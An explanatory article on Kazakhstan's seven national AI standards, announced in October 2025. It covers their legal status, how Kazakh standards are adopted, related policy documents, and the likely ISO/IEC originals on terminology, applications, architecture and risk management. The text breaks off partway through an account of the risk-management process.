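# Kazakhstan's National Standards for Artificial Intelligence

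## What did Kazakhstan approve, and what is a national standard?

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Trade and Integration announced the country's first national standards for artificial intelligence (AI), a set of seven technical documents. The official then in charge of them said they build on texts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes most of its general AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The ministry's Committee for Technical Regulation and Metrology (the Committee) is responsible for this work and approves national standards.

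In its short official announcement on gov.kz, *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence*, the ministry presents the seven standards as uniform rules for everyone who works with AI, from developers and businesses to government agencies. It writes that they cover all key stages of the AI life cycle, which is the path of a system from first idea through design, data, testing and use to retirement. That phrase is probably best taken loosely, because the ministry's examples are subjects rather than stages: general concepts, system architecture, risk management and big data analysis.

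The ministry gives a number for only one of the seven standards, ISO/IEC 5339, which covers AI applications in general, from chatbots to medical systems. It also says that the standards could become a basis for certifying organisations and that a testing centre is being prepared.

Government agencies, IT communities and scientific organisations took part in drafting the standards. The ministry names two participants: National Information Technologies JSC, which operates Kazakhstan's e-government infrastructure, and the Internet Association of Kazakhstan. At least one drafter therefore runs the kind of state systems to which the standards might apply. The ministry does not say who worked on which standard.

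### When did it happen?

The announcement on gov.kz has no date, so the chronology has to come from elsewhere.

On 17 October 2025 the Committee's chair, Zhanna Yessenbekova, spoke at "Central Asia and ISO", a regional meeting in Astana attended by ISO's Secretary-General, Sergio Mujica. The Caspian Post, in *Kazakhstan Advances AI Governance with Seven New National Standards*, quoted her as saying that the country "is already developing" seven AI standards that year from ISO documents, in areas including terminology, risk management and system architecture. Mediabase, a picture archive, gives the date in *Kazakhstan is developing seven national standards in artificial intelligence* (2025).

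By 26 October the wording had changed. Kazinform's *Kazakhstan Adopts National Standards in AI* (2025) uses "adopts" in its headline but "drew up" in its first sentence. The article cites the ministry's press service and follows the official announcement closely, including the example of ChatGPT, so the undated gov.kz page very likely dates from the same days. The article is also firmer about certification than the ministry's English page. In Kazinform's version the standards "will" be the basis for certification, while on the ministry's page they "could" be.

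The sources support an announcement in late October 2025, but they do not show when the Committee signed anything. Some accounts give the date as February 2026. That cannot be when the standards were first announced, because Kazinform had carried the ministry's message about four months earlier. It may be when the standards took effect or when the news was reposted, but this is a guess. No ministry statement from that month has been found, nor has an approval order or a date of entry into force.

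### Standards, laws and technical regulations

A standard is an agreed written description of how to make, name, measure or manage something. For example, A4 paper fits printers from different makers because paper mills and printer companies follow the same published dimensions. Standards can also define terms and procedures, as most AI standards do.

Kazakhstan's law *On standardization* (2018) defines a national standard broadly, as a standardisation document that the authorised state agency has approved and that a wide range of users can obtain. It may set out terms and definitions, classifications, test methods, requirements for management systems, or general "organizational and methodological" provisions for a field. A glossary of AI terms can therefore be a national standard, as can a test procedure for a boiler. Applying a national standard is voluntary unless legislation makes it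 compulsory.

Compulsory product requirements are set out in a different kind of document, the technical regulation. A speech on the standardisation bill, parlam.kz's *Выступление по законопроекту «О стандартизации»*, attributes this separation to two international commitments. The 2014 treaty of the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), the customs and trade bloc to which Kazakhstan belongs, limits technical regulation to compulsory product requirements. The World Trade Organization's rules, which Kazakhstan took on in 2015, treat diverging national standards as a barrier to trade. The speaker concluded that standards should be recommendations and mostly match international texts, while compulsory requirements belong in technical regulations. A separate statute, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *О техническом регулировании* (2020), now governs the compulsory requirements.

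At a briefing in July 2026, the Committee's acting chair, Bauyrzhan Kasymov, said that the EAEU had adopted 53 technical regulations. Of these, 48 are in force, and they govern more than 85% of the products on the market, according to «Астана» телеарнасы's *ЕАЭО шеңберінде 53 техникалық регламент қабылданды* (2026). Kazakhstan can also write its own technical regulations, and one on coal took effect in March 2026.

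A law takes precedence over both. The most relevant one here is the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI Law of 17 November 2025, which defines AI as a "functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans". An international standard on terminology may well define AI differently. If it does, the law prevails in any legal dispute, and the state can cancel a national standard that contradicts legislation. The timing is awkward because the ministry announced the standards about three weeks before the law existed in its final form.

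Standards also differ in whether they mainly set requirements or give guidance. ISO and IEC reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If a standard reads "the organisation shall record which data trained the system", an auditor can ask for the record and report a failure if there is none. If the sentence used "should" instead, a missing record would not be a failure. A requirements standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages AI, contains enough "shall" sentences for someone to claim conformity and for an outsider to check the claim. A guidance standard consists mainly of "should" sentences and explanation. ISO/IEC 5339, the only text that the Kazakh ministry identifies by number, is titled "Guidance for AI applications".

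### Where the international texts come from

ISO, founded in 1947, brings together national standards bodies, one per country. IEC, founded in 1906, deals with electrical and electronic technology. Computing doesn't belong clearly to either, so in 1987 they set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. In 2017 that committee created a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. The American national standards body, ANSI, runs SC 42's secretariat.

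Countries belong to SC 42 through their national standards bodies. Participating members must vote, while observing members may follow the work and comment. Experts nominated by these bodies write the standards in working groups, which divide the field into foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational methods. The subjects in the Kazakh announcement fit this division fairly well. Concepts and architecture fall under foundational standards, big data under data, risk under trustworthiness, and ISO/IEC 5339 under use cases and applications.

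A new text starts as a proposal on which the participating members vote. If enough of them agree and supply experts, a working group writes a draft and revises it after the subcommittee comments. An enquiry draft then goes to national bodies well beyond the subcommittee. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The text is then published, sometimes after a further vote on a final draft. Development commonly takes about three years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI, so the texts tend to cover vocabulary and process rather than any particular kind of model.

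ISO and IEC publications take effect in a country only when a national body adopts them, either unchanged or with stated changes. Kazakhstan also wants a larger role in the stages before adoption. At the July 2026 briefing, Kasymov said the country had put forward candidates for the ISO Council and ISO's Technical Management Board for 2027–2029.

### How Kazakhstan makes a national standard

The Committee and KazStandard do most of the work on national standards. The Committee approves the yearly plan and the standards themselves. KazStandard (the Kazakhstan Institute of Standardization and Metrology), a state enterprise that dates from a government decree of October 2020, does the technical work. KazStandard's *General information* lists its tasks, which include drawing up the plan, examining drafts, translating documents, setting up and closing technical committees, and keeping the register.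 KazStandard belongs to the Committee, so the body that examines drafts is subordinate to the body that approves them.

The steps below follow the Republic of Kazakhstan's standardisation law, except where another source appears.

1. Planning. KazStandard assembles a national standardisation plan each year from proposals by ministries, the National Chamber of Entrepreneurs, business associations, technical committees and anyone else with an interest. The Committee approves it. Developers may also start a standard on their own initiative, outside the plan.
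2. Drafting. An interested party writes the draft: a ministry, a company, an association. When the source is an international standard, this step is mostly translation and adaptation. KazStandard posts a notice on its website when the work begins and another when it ends.
3. Discussion. The draft stays on KazStandard's website for sixty calendar days of public comment. During the same period the relevant technical committee, a voluntary body of specialists from the sector, has to discuss it. If no such committee exists, KazStandard holds the discussion itself.
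4. Examination. The developer sends the draft to KazStandard. The detailed rules, Adilet's *Об утверждении Правил разработки, согласования, экспертизы, утверждения, регистрации, учета, изменения, пересмотра, отмены*, provide for texts in both Kazakh and Russian and for a decision by a commission. They also allow for sending the file back to the developer for more work.
5. Approval. The Committee approves the standard once the participants have reached consensus. Standards that affect safety are an exception: there the state decides, after consulting the ministry concerned.
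6. Registration. KazStandard enters the standard in the national register, a compulsory step, and adds the text to the state collection of technical documents.

Kazakhstan's Ministry of Trade and Integration keeps amending the detailed rules, most visibly through orders such as *О внесении изменения в приказ Министра по инвестициям и развитию Республики Казахстан* (2024).

A draft still open to real change on 17 October could not have completed the sixty days of public comment by 26 October. Either the comment period had already ended when Yessenbekova spoke of standards in development, and only formalities remained, or the press service announced the approval before the Committee had formally given it. The first explanation fits the ministry's phrase "has approved" somewhat better.

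The full designation of a Kazakh national standard consists of the letters ST RK, a number and the year of approval. For example, in 2025 the Committee approved ST RK ISO/IEC 15408-4-2025, which is based on the international standard ISO/IEC 15408-4 and is listed in gov.kz's *Kazakhstan has approved new national standards for data protection and digital security*. The announcement of the AI standards gives only "ISO/IEC 5339", without the year of approval.

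A Kazakh company could use ISO/IEC 5339 without its adoption as a national standard, because the standardisation law lets organisations apply an international standard directly if they notify the national body. Adoption adds an official text in the country's languages, an entry in the register, and a designation that Kazakh legislation and contracts can cite. The state distributes the official texts of most national standards free of charge, but the exceptions include those derived from international standards. If all seven AI standards are, as Yessenbekova's description implies, the developers, businesses and agencies whom the ministry addresses will have to buy them.

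The seven AI standards are a very small part of the state collection, which Kasymov put at about 76,000 documents in July 2026. He said that the year's plan contained 57 new standards and named AI among the priorities, along with fraud prevention, tourism, services and access for people with disabilities. KazStandard's home page lists 37,832 international standards, 27,337 GOSTs (the standards of the Soviet Union and its successor states) and 9,743 ST RK, which are national standards in the strict sense. The ST RK make up about an eighth of the collection, and international standards make up about half. The U.S. Commerce Department's undated guide for exporters, the *Kazakhstan Country Commercial Guide*, gives somewhat lower figures of 73,000 documents, including 35,347 international standards. KazStandard routinely adopts ISO texts, but AI was a new subject in 2025.

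### The Concept behind the standards

The ministry presents the seven standards as a step in carrying out the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence for 2024–2029 (the Concept), a government policy paper that sets out what the state had promised.

Interfax's *Kazakh govt adopts AI Development Concept until 2029* (2024) reported the adoption on 16 July 2024, but the resolution, No. 592, is dated 24 July. This eight-day gap between the news and the document's date is one more reason not to treat October 2025 as the legal date of the standards.

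The whole text is available in a Japanese translation, the Government of Kazakhstan's *2024～2029年の人工知能（AI）開発コンセプト* (2024). Kazakhstan started from a modest position, ranking 72nd of 193 countries in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights. The government lists a lack of vision, poor infrastructure and a shortage of skilled people among the country's weaknesses. The plan has eight numerical targets and six directions: data, infrastructure, human capital, research, legal regulation, and an "acceleration programme" to bring AI products into industry and government.

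| Target in the Concept | First year | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets collected (cumulative) | 20 (2024) | 120 |
| AI products built on the national AI platform | 5 (2025) | 25 |
| Universities and colleges with AI courses | 5% (2024) | 60% |
| Public awareness of AI products and technologies | 5% (2024) | 60% |
| Articles in academic journals | 30 (2024) | 200 |
| AI patents | 1 (2024) | 20 |
| Successful companies among AI start-ups | 1% (2024) | 25% |
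| AI products in industry through the acceleration programme | 5 (2025) | 25 |

None of the eight targets is based on the number of standards. The target for the fifth direction, legal regulation, is the share of successful start-ups, which is an odd measure of the quality of rules.

The text mentions standards in three places. In its survey of gaps in the law, the government says that no national standards or technical regulations exist for AI products and technologies. Under the fifth direction, it commits to writing both, with a minimum set of technical requirements so that AI products reach a basic level of quality, accuracy and safety. Finally, measure 36 of the action plan calls for a yearly report on international AI standards by sector. The action plan includes a measure for the AI Law, due in December 2025, but none for drafting the national standards.

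English-language summaries can make the Concept's coverage of standards seem fuller than it is. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan’s Concept for the development of artificial intelligence for 2024–2029* (2024) mentions standards for data security, algorithmic fairness and risk management. In the Concept, those subjects appear mostly as general principles, and the passage on standardisation is a single sentence about product requirements.

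The seven standards deliver only part of what that sentence promised. The government promised both national standards and technical regulations, but the 2025 announcement covers only standards. It also promised minimum requirements for products, but the subjects the ministry lists mostly concern concepts, architecture and management, and a document that defines terms cannot set a minimum accuracy. This may be less of a lapse than it sounds, because shared vocabulary usually comes before testable requirements. The Concept also states the principle of "technology first, regulation afterwards", under which the state tightens rules as practice shows the need, and voluntary standards suit that principle well.

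The Concept lists nine ministries and agencies responsible for carrying it out, led by the digital ministry. Oddly, the Ministry of Trade and Integration, which oversees standardisation, is not among them. Measure 36 does not name it either, though the phrase "central state bodies" could include it.

### The Digital Qazaqstan strategy

On 9 June 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed decree No. 1311, which approved a national strategy, broader than the Concept, for digitalisation and the "total" introduction of AI by 2029. The decree, published in Казахстанская правда as *Указ Президента Республики Казахстан* (2026), gave the government and other state bodies three months to write an action plan and made the heads of state bodies personally answerable for the key targets. None of its five points repeals the Concept, so both appear to apply until 2029, with the president's strategy ranking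 higher.

The strategy has three directions, for citizens, business and the state apparatus, and much larger figures than the Concept. According to the AI ministry's summary on gov.kz, *Kazakhstan has adopted the National Strategy "Digital Qazaqstan" until 2029*, the government expects digitalisation and AI to add an average of 1.5 percentage points a year to GDP by the end of 2029. It also expects 10.5 to 16.5 billion dollars of investment over three years. The plans include a computing hub of up to one gigawatt, at least double the current IT service exports, and at least three "unicorns", start-ups worth a billion dollars or more.

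That summary uses the word "standards" for encryption and for smart cities, which are meant to cover at least 70% of the urban population, but not for the seven AI standards. The minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, describes the country's AI economy as a stack of five levels, from energy and infrastructure at the bottom to applied services at the top, and none of them is standardisation. The strategy could still matter a good deal to the standards indirectly. A state that pushes AI into every ministry and major industry within three years will need common terms and an agreed way of handling risk, and the seven standards are already available for this. Whether officials use them probably depends more on the action plan than on the strategy.

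### Other documents that the press calls AI standards

Several other Kazakh documents on AI or closely related subjects use the word "standard". Legally, a national standard has an ST RK designation and the Committee's approval, and most of these documents have neither.

In September 2025, a month before the seven standards, the ministers of education and of digital development signed a joint order on AI in schools, colleges and vocational institutions for 2025–2029. It includes provisions on ethical use, data protection and academic integrity. This order is the most likely source of confusion, because The Astana Times reported it under the headline *Kazakhstan Establishes National Standards for Artificial Intelligence in Education*. The article itself more accurately calls the document a framework. A presidential decree on AI in secondary education followed, and gov.kz's *The Head of State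 has signed the Decree* gives 1 July 2026 as the deadline for the government's action plan under it.

In August 2026, Kazakhstan approved a "professional standard" for digitalisation and AI in energy, «Астана» телеарнасы reported in *Қазақстанда «Энергетикадағы цифрландыру және жасанды интеллектіні қолдану» кәсіби стандарты бекітілді* (2026). The Ministry of Energy approved it under the Law on Professional Qualifications, according to Qazaq Green's *Kazakhstan approves professional standard for digitalization and AI in energy*. A professional standard describes what people in an occupation should know and be able to do. It is used for training and hiring and does not set requirements for AI systems.

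The encryption and security standards of 2025 are full national standards, with the Committee's approval and ST RK numbers, but they are not part of the seven. They protect data and state information systems in general, and include a block cipher (ST RK 4009-2025) and requirements for cryptographic tools (ST RK 1073-2025, which replaced a text from 2007).

On 8 October 2026, almost a year after the seven standards, the newspaper Время reported that Kazakhstan had added to the list by approving rules for using AI in production (*В Казахстане утвердили правила применения ИИ на производстве*, 2026).

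## Which seven standards are they, and what do the ones on terms and applications say?

ISO/IEC 5339 is the only one of the seven standards whose number is public. KazStandard's national register should contain the other six, but no list of them is known in Kazakh, Russian or English.

It is still possible to guess at some of the standards from the subjects officials mentioned, because ISO and IEC have published only a few general AI standards on each subject. The ministry has confirmed only the number in the first row of the table below, and the other matches are inferences.

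| Kazakh standard | Likely ISO/IEC original | Text changed? | Kind of text | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST RK ISO/IEC 5339 (year of approval unknown) | ISO/IEC 5339:2024, Guidance for AI applications | Probably not | Guidance | The ministry gives the number |
| Number unknown; on terminology and general concepts | ISO/IEC 22989:2022, AI concepts and terminology | Unknown | Definitions and explanation | Strong inference |
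| Number unknown; on system architecture | ISO/IEC 23053:2022, Framework for AI systems using machine learning | Unknown | Mainly description | Moderate inference |
| Number unknown; on risk management | ISO/IEC 23894:2023, Guidance on risk management | Unknown | Guidance | Strong inference |
| Number unknown; on big data analysis | ISO/IEC 24668:2022, Process management framework for big data analytics | Unknown | Process framework | Moderate inference |
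| Sixth standard | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Seventh standard | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

ISO/IEC 22989, which covers terminology, is probably the safest guess for one of the seven. Yessenbekova listed terminology as one of three areas, according to The Caspian Post. ISO/IEC 22989 is also the only normative reference (a document that readers need in order to apply a standard) in ISO/IEC 5339, the guidance on applications. If Kazakhstan adopted ISO/IEC 5339 without it, Kazakh readers would have a text full of terms defined elsewhere.

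The case for ISO/IEC 23053 is weaker. It describes the components of a machine-learning system, but its title uses the word "framework", while the officials spoke of architecture. ISO/IEC 5392 has "reference architecture" in its title, but it covers knowledge engineering, which seems too narrow a subject for one of a country's first seven AI standards.

The last two standards remain unidentified. The ministry writes that one of the seven deals with user privacy, which could mean a sixth standard or a passage in one of the five above. ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI, would fit the ministry's remarks about certification, but no official has named it.

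The ministry also hasn't explained whether Kazakhstan altered any of the texts. A national standard that keeps the ISO/IEC number after its national prefix has usually been adopted unchanged. If the AI standards follow the pattern of the 2025 security standards on gov.kz, the full designation of the first is probably ST RK ISO/IEC 5339-2025. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 22989 without modification, and India did the same with both ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5339.

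### ISO/IEC 5339: describing an AI application

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications* (2024) is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC 5339 and keeps the wording of the original, which ISO/IEC published in January 2024. India proposed the standard, and Shrikant Bhat, a member of India's national AI committee, led the drafting.

The standard on applications is meant to give people with different jobs and levels of technical knowledge a common way to describe an AI application. Its central question is "What are the characteristics and considerations of an AI application?" It is general and leaves engineering detail to other standards.

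It separates three things that people often call "the AI". An AI model is a mathematical representation of a process, such as a neural network or a decision tree. An AI system uses a model to do something, such as recognise images. An AI application uses that ability in a particular setting, usually together with ordinary software. A customer-service chatbot, for example, combines a system that interprets language with a conversation builder and a tool for gauging the customer's mood.

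The ministry's examples on gov.kz closely match those in the standard. The standard describes a chatbot from the company LivePerson, a Fujitsu system that inspects wind turbine blades, and image analysis for pathologists. The ministry also mentions ChatGPT, which is probably its own addition.

An application counts as AI if it has at least one of these characteristics:

- it contains a model that acquires information, with or without human intervention;
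- it applies the model's results to decisions, predictions or recommendations;
- its makers improve it by evaluating the outcomes of its use.

The model may consist of rules that programmers wrote by hand, so the category is much wider than machine learning.

To describe an application, an organisation sets out who is involved, what they do, and how, when, where and why they do it. It does this from three viewpoints, which the standard calls "make", "use" and "impact". Each party has a place in the life cycle and a list of questions that it "should at least address". The table gives a selection.

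| Party | Viewpoint | Life-cycle stages | Some of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI producer, which designs, develops, tests and deploys the product | Make | All | Where do the data come from? Does the organisation manage risk? |
| Data provider | Make | Design and development; verification and validation | How does it measure data quality? What bias might the data contain? |
| AI developer | Make | Design and development; verification and validation | Why this model? What are the criteria for updating it? |
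| AI application provider, which packages the system for customers | Make, in part | Deployment; operation and monitoring | What are the limitations? How does the application recover from failure? |
| AI customer, which has a business relationship with the provider | Use | All | What is the level of automation? Who judges effectiveness, and by what measure? |
| AI user | Use | Deployment; operation and monitoring | The same list as for customers |
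| Community | Impact | Deployment; operation and monitoring | Who measures the impact, and how often? What recourse do people have? |
| Regulators and policy makers | Impact | Deployment; operation and monitoring | Who is responsible? How will they monitor compliance? |

One organisation can have several of these roles. Customers are involved at every stage because they create the demand and producers often consult them at the start. A data provider may be involved again after deployment, when a machine-learning model needs fresh data for checking.

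Some of the lists are more useful than others. A producer can assign its questions to named employees and keep the answers, but "the community" has no office to do this, and the standard doesn't make anyone else responsible for answering on its behalf. Customers and users share a single list, although a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can find out how it works far more easily than the nurse who reads its output.

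Fujitsu's blade inspection system is an example of a completed description. The turbine manufacturer makes more than 5,000 blades a year, some of them 75 metres long, and a skilled inspector needs up to six hours to evaluate the ultrasonic scans of a single blade. Fujitsu's software converts the scans into colour images, and a deep-learning model marks the suspect regions, which cuts the evaluation time by 80%. In the description, Fujitsu is the producer, developer and application provider, and the scanner vendor provides the data. The manufacturer is the customer and its inspectors are the users. The community consists of electricity companies, their users and the people who live near the turbines.

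The example also shows that an organisation can fill in the tables without settling the hard questions. The model finds more than 95% of defects, and inspectors need to examine only the regions it marks, so they would probably overlook a defect it missed. The tables record the neighbours' worries about damage from a faulty turbine, but not what recourse the neighbours would have.

If Kazakhstan adopted the text unchanged, some passages will seem odd there. One states that no coordinated legal requirements for AI exist at the national level or any other. That was already doubtful as a worldwide claim in 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with Kazakhstan's own AI Law. Another lists "virtual ethics" among the established ethical frameworks, almost certainly an error for "virtue ethics".

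### ISO/IEC 22989: the vocabulary

The terminology standard is probably based on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The ISO/IEC document begins with a glossary whose seven groups of terms include data, neural networks, trustworthiness and computer vision. It then explains the concepts, life cycle and fields of AI at greater length. ISO (2022) recommends it for companies, government agencies and non-profit organisations, and as a basis for writing other standards.

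ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that humans have defined. The definition does not require the system to learn or to match human performance. A program that recommends loans by following a bank's written rules can qualify, and so can a neural network trained on past loans.

The life cycle has eight stages:

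1. Inception, when an organisation decides what problem the system should solve and whether to build it.
2. Design and development, which includes preparing data and training or programming the model.
3. Verification and validation, when testers check the system against its specification and its intended use.
4. Deployment, when the organisation installs the system where people will use it.
5. Operation and monitoring, when the system is running and staff watch for errors and changes in performance.
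6. Continuous validation, which is mainly for systems that go on learning in use and so need repeated tests.
7. Re-evaluation, when the organisation asks whether the system still meets its objectives.
8. Retirement, when the organisation takes the system out of use and deals with what remains, including its data.

A system can pass through some stages several times. For example, a bank that re-evaluates its loan model after a change in interest rates may send it back to design and development.

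The main roles are provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authority. An AI subject is a person or organisation that the system affects, such as the loan applicant the bank's model assesses. ISO/IEC 5339 mentions this role briefly but has no separate list of questions for it, so the applicant falls under the community group.

These definitions are useful when two parties disagree about what a term means. Suppose a Kazakh hospital buys software for reading X-rays, and the contract requires the supplier to "validate" it. In machine learning, validation data are examples that developers set aside for comparing and adjusting models, so the supplier could point to a good score on such data and claim to have done the work. The standards, however, distinguish verification, which confirms that a system fulfils its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms with objective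 evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Under these definitions, the hospital could ask for evidence from patients and scanners like its own.

Auditors have the same difficulty. If two auditors check that a company monitors "its AI systems" but define the term differently, they will inspect different programs. Shared terms make it harder for either side to change the meaning of a promise after signing it, though they don't settle how accurate the X-ray software must be.

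### How the AI Law defines AI

Kazakh companies also have to deal with the definitions in Article 1 of the AI Law, which differ from the ISO/IEC ones in ways that could matter. The law's definition of AI includes the imitation of human cognitive functions and also a benchmark of results comparable or superior to those of human intellectual activity. The benchmark also appears in the Russian text of the September 2025 bill from the lower house of parliament, so it is not a product of the English translation.

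ISO/IEC 22989 defines "artificial intelligence" as a field, the research and development of AI systems and their applications, so comparing the definitions of an AI system makes more sense. The law defines an AI system as an information technology object that functions on the basis of one or more AI models. It defines an AI model as a software product for specialised tasks that can adapt to changing conditions, learn from accumulated experience and optimise its own work.

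The largest difference concerns learning. A tax office's program that applies fixed, hand-written rules can be an AI system under the ISO/IEC texts, but probably not under the law, because it does not learn. The definitions may also differ on quality. A model that recognises handwriting much worse than a clerk does is still an AI system under the ISO/IEC texts. Its status under the law is unclear, because the definition of AI includes a human benchmark that may or may not also apply to the definition of an AI system.

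Large language models, which produce text after training on very large collections of writing, don't fit the law's wording neatly. They do many kinds of work rather than "specialised tasks", and most don't change their parameters while people use them, so "learning from accumulated experience" describes their training better than their operation. But the law also defines a "text request" as a task or message that a user sends to an AI system. Lawmakers almost certainly had chatbots in mind when they wrote that, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that the law excludes these models.

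Such cases can be settled under Article 13 of the law, which lets the state body responsible for AI approve criteria for which information technology objects count as AI systems. If those criteria differ from ISO/IEC 22989, a company may need one inventory of AI systems for the state and a longer one for partners who use the standard.

The word "user" could cause more everyday trouble than the definition of AI. The law defines a user as someone who uses an AI system for a specific function or task. Article 7 gives rights to "the user, in relation to whom decisions are made". Our loan applicant faces such a decision but may never touch the system, which a bank employee operates. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the employee would be a user and the applicant a subject. A contract that takes its definition of "user" from the standard and the applicant's rights from the law could easily assign a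 duty to the wrong person.

### ISO/IEC 23053: the parts of a machine-learning system

ISO/IEC 23053, the likely original of the standard on system architecture, covers only AI that learns from data. It divides such a system into four parts. The task is the problem to solve, such as sorting items into classes, predicting a number or spotting anomalies. The model turns an input into an answer. The data are used to train and test the model, and later as its input when it is in use. The tools are the software and methods for preparing data, training the model and measuring its performance.

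The standard arranges the work as a pipeline, which is easiest to follow with Fujitsu's blades:

1. Data acquisition: the developer collects ultrasonic scans of blades.
2. Data preparation: the developer cleans the scans, converts them into colour images and labels the known defects.
3. Modelling: the developer chooses a type of model and trains it. A training program adjusts the model's parameters until its answers agree well enough with the labels.
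4. Verification and validation: testers run the model on scans that it didn't meet in training and count the defects that it misses and the false alarms.
5. Deployment: engineers install the model at the factory and connect it to the scanners.
6. Operation: inspectors use the results while staff monitor performance.

Work can return to an earlier step. Fujitsu rechecks its model a certain time after its last training. It also does so when the factory introduces a new production process, because blades made differently may have defects that the old scans didn't contain.

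### Do the texts fit language models and agents?

ISO and IEC published the vocabulary in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and it is now dated. Its examples of machine-learning algorithms are neural networks, Bayesian networks, decision trees and support vector machines. A reader can correctly place a large language model under neural networks and natural language processing, but that is not very informative.

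The pipeline in ISO/IEC 23053 suits companies that train language models fairly well, since they also collect and clean data, then train, test and deploy a model. It fits less well at the beginning and the end. Fujitsu knew the task before it gathered any scans, whereas a language model is trained mainly to predict text, and customers find uses for it afterwards. That makes testing harder, because no single measure, such as a count of missed defects, can show how well the model does at legal drafting, translation and programming.

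The division of roles is harder to apply when a company builds on another company's model. A bank in Almaty might build a chatbot on a foreign company's model, which it reaches over the internet. The bank would be that company's customer and also the application provider, and perhaps the producer, for its own clients. ISO/IEC 5339 tells producers to ask which data went into the model and where they came from. The bank may be unable to answer, because developers of leading models often disclose little about their training data. It can also change the chatbot's behaviour considerably without retraining the model, by rewriting the instructions or connecting a new database. The standard tells application providers to consider when they will review updates, but a bank that takes "update" to mean retraining will overlook most of the important changes.

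The general concepts apply better than the practical advice to agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, for instance by operating other software. ISO/IEC 22989 has an entry on agents in the long-established sense of something that senses its environment and acts on it. ISO/IEC 5339 allows for applications that decide and act without human intervention, but its question about the level of automation appears only in the list for customers and users. The lists for producers and developers contain nothing specific about which accounts an agent may open, how much money it may spend or who can stop it halfway through a task. A company that deploys agents would have to write those questions itself.

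ISO and IEC are revising the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989. Its ISO page, which reflects changes up to at least December 2025, lists two amendments in development. The first, which is intended to add generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), had reached the stage where national bodies vote on a draft. The second was a newly approved project. The British Standards Institution's catalogue describes ISO/IEC 22989 as current but under review. The subcommittee has also worked on a generative AI amendment to ISO/IEC 23053. ISO/IEC 5339 is newer, and its first full review would come around 2029 under the usual five-year cycle.

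If Kazakhstan adopted the 2022 vocabulary, the Committee will have to approve each amendment separately, and until it does, the Kazakh text will lack the terms for the kind of system the ministry gave as its first example.

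## What do the standards on risk, governance and data analysis ask of an organisation?

An organisation that follows the ISO/IEC texts on these subjects has to find out where it uses AI, work out what could go wrong, decide how much risk it will accept, put people in charge and keep records. The texts describe this work in some detail, but the organisation has to make the hardest decisions itself, such as how many errors are too many.

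Press coverage, such as The Caspian Post's headline, mentions governance (how leaders direct and supervise an organisation), but officials did not list it among the subjects. ISO/IEC 38507 on governance is therefore a weaker guess for the Kazakh set than ISO/IEC 23894 on risk or ISO/IEC 24668 on big data. ISO/IEC 38507 still belongs with them in practice, because ISO/IEC 23894 refers readers to it for the board's role.

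### An example: finding strokes on brain scans

Cerebra is a Kazakh AI system that looks for signs of stroke in computed tomography (CT) scans of the brain. A stroke is ischaemic if a clot blocks a blood vessel and haemorrhagic if a vessel bleeds. Drugs that dissolve clots can save a patient with an ischaemic stroke but can make a bleed much worse, so doctors need to know quickly which type a patient has. Kazakhstan recorded about 49,000 strokes in 2024, and 11.8% of the patients died in hospital, according to The Astana Times' *Faster than Stroke*.

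Pokidaev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Moves to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, reports that more than 700 Kazakh medical facilities use AI to assist doctors. According to The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation* page, 17 stroke centres use Cerebra, which has analysed scans from more than 23,500 patients there since September 2025. An earlier article in The Times of Central Asia counted nine centres. *AI Boosts Early Detection of Stroke and Cancer Across Kazakhstan*, in The Caspian Post, gives the plan as 33 centres by 2026, so the rollout seems to be well behind schedule. The same article reports a 40% rise in the use of clot-dissolving treatment, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many of those patients recovered.

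World Health Expo's *CerebraAI on the cusp of saving the lives of stroke patients* reports the company's claim that Cerebra tells a bleed from a clot with 99% accuracy and gives a result in two to three minutes. That accuracy figure doesn't measure how often the system misses a stroke altogether. Two city hospitals in Shymkent have installed Cerebra, but only doctors make diagnoses and prescribe treatment there, Время reported in July 2026.

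Suppose another hospital wants to install a similar system. This hospital is invented, and so are all its numbers.

### ISO/IEC 23894: managing risk

ISO 31000 is ISO's general standard on risk, which any kind of organisation can use. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), supplements it. It follows the same clause structure and adds advice where AI calls for it. Elsewhere it only refers the reader to ISO 31000, so an organisation needs both documents. For example, it gives no AI-specific advice on three of the eight general principles of risk management.

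Both standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. Faster treatment therefore belongs in the hospital's assessment along with missed strokes. ISO/IEC warns that other standards use "risk" only for possible harm and that the difference often causes confusion. Hospital safety staff will probably use the narrower sense.

Azerbaijan's edition, AZSTAND's *İnformasiya texnologiyaları* (2024), is identical to the international text. So is the European edition, which BSI publishes in Britain as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024).

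The process has seven steps, and the organisation consults the people whom the system affects throughout:

1. Context and criteria. The organisation lists where it develops or uses AI and whom this affects, from patients and suppliers to regulators and local communities. It then decides how to measure risks and how much risk it will accept. The hospital's list may be longer than its managers expect. It would include any assistant like Alima, which automates medical paperwork for 4,205 Kazakh doctors. The organisation should also consider its own competence, so a hospital without data specialists has reason to accept less risk.
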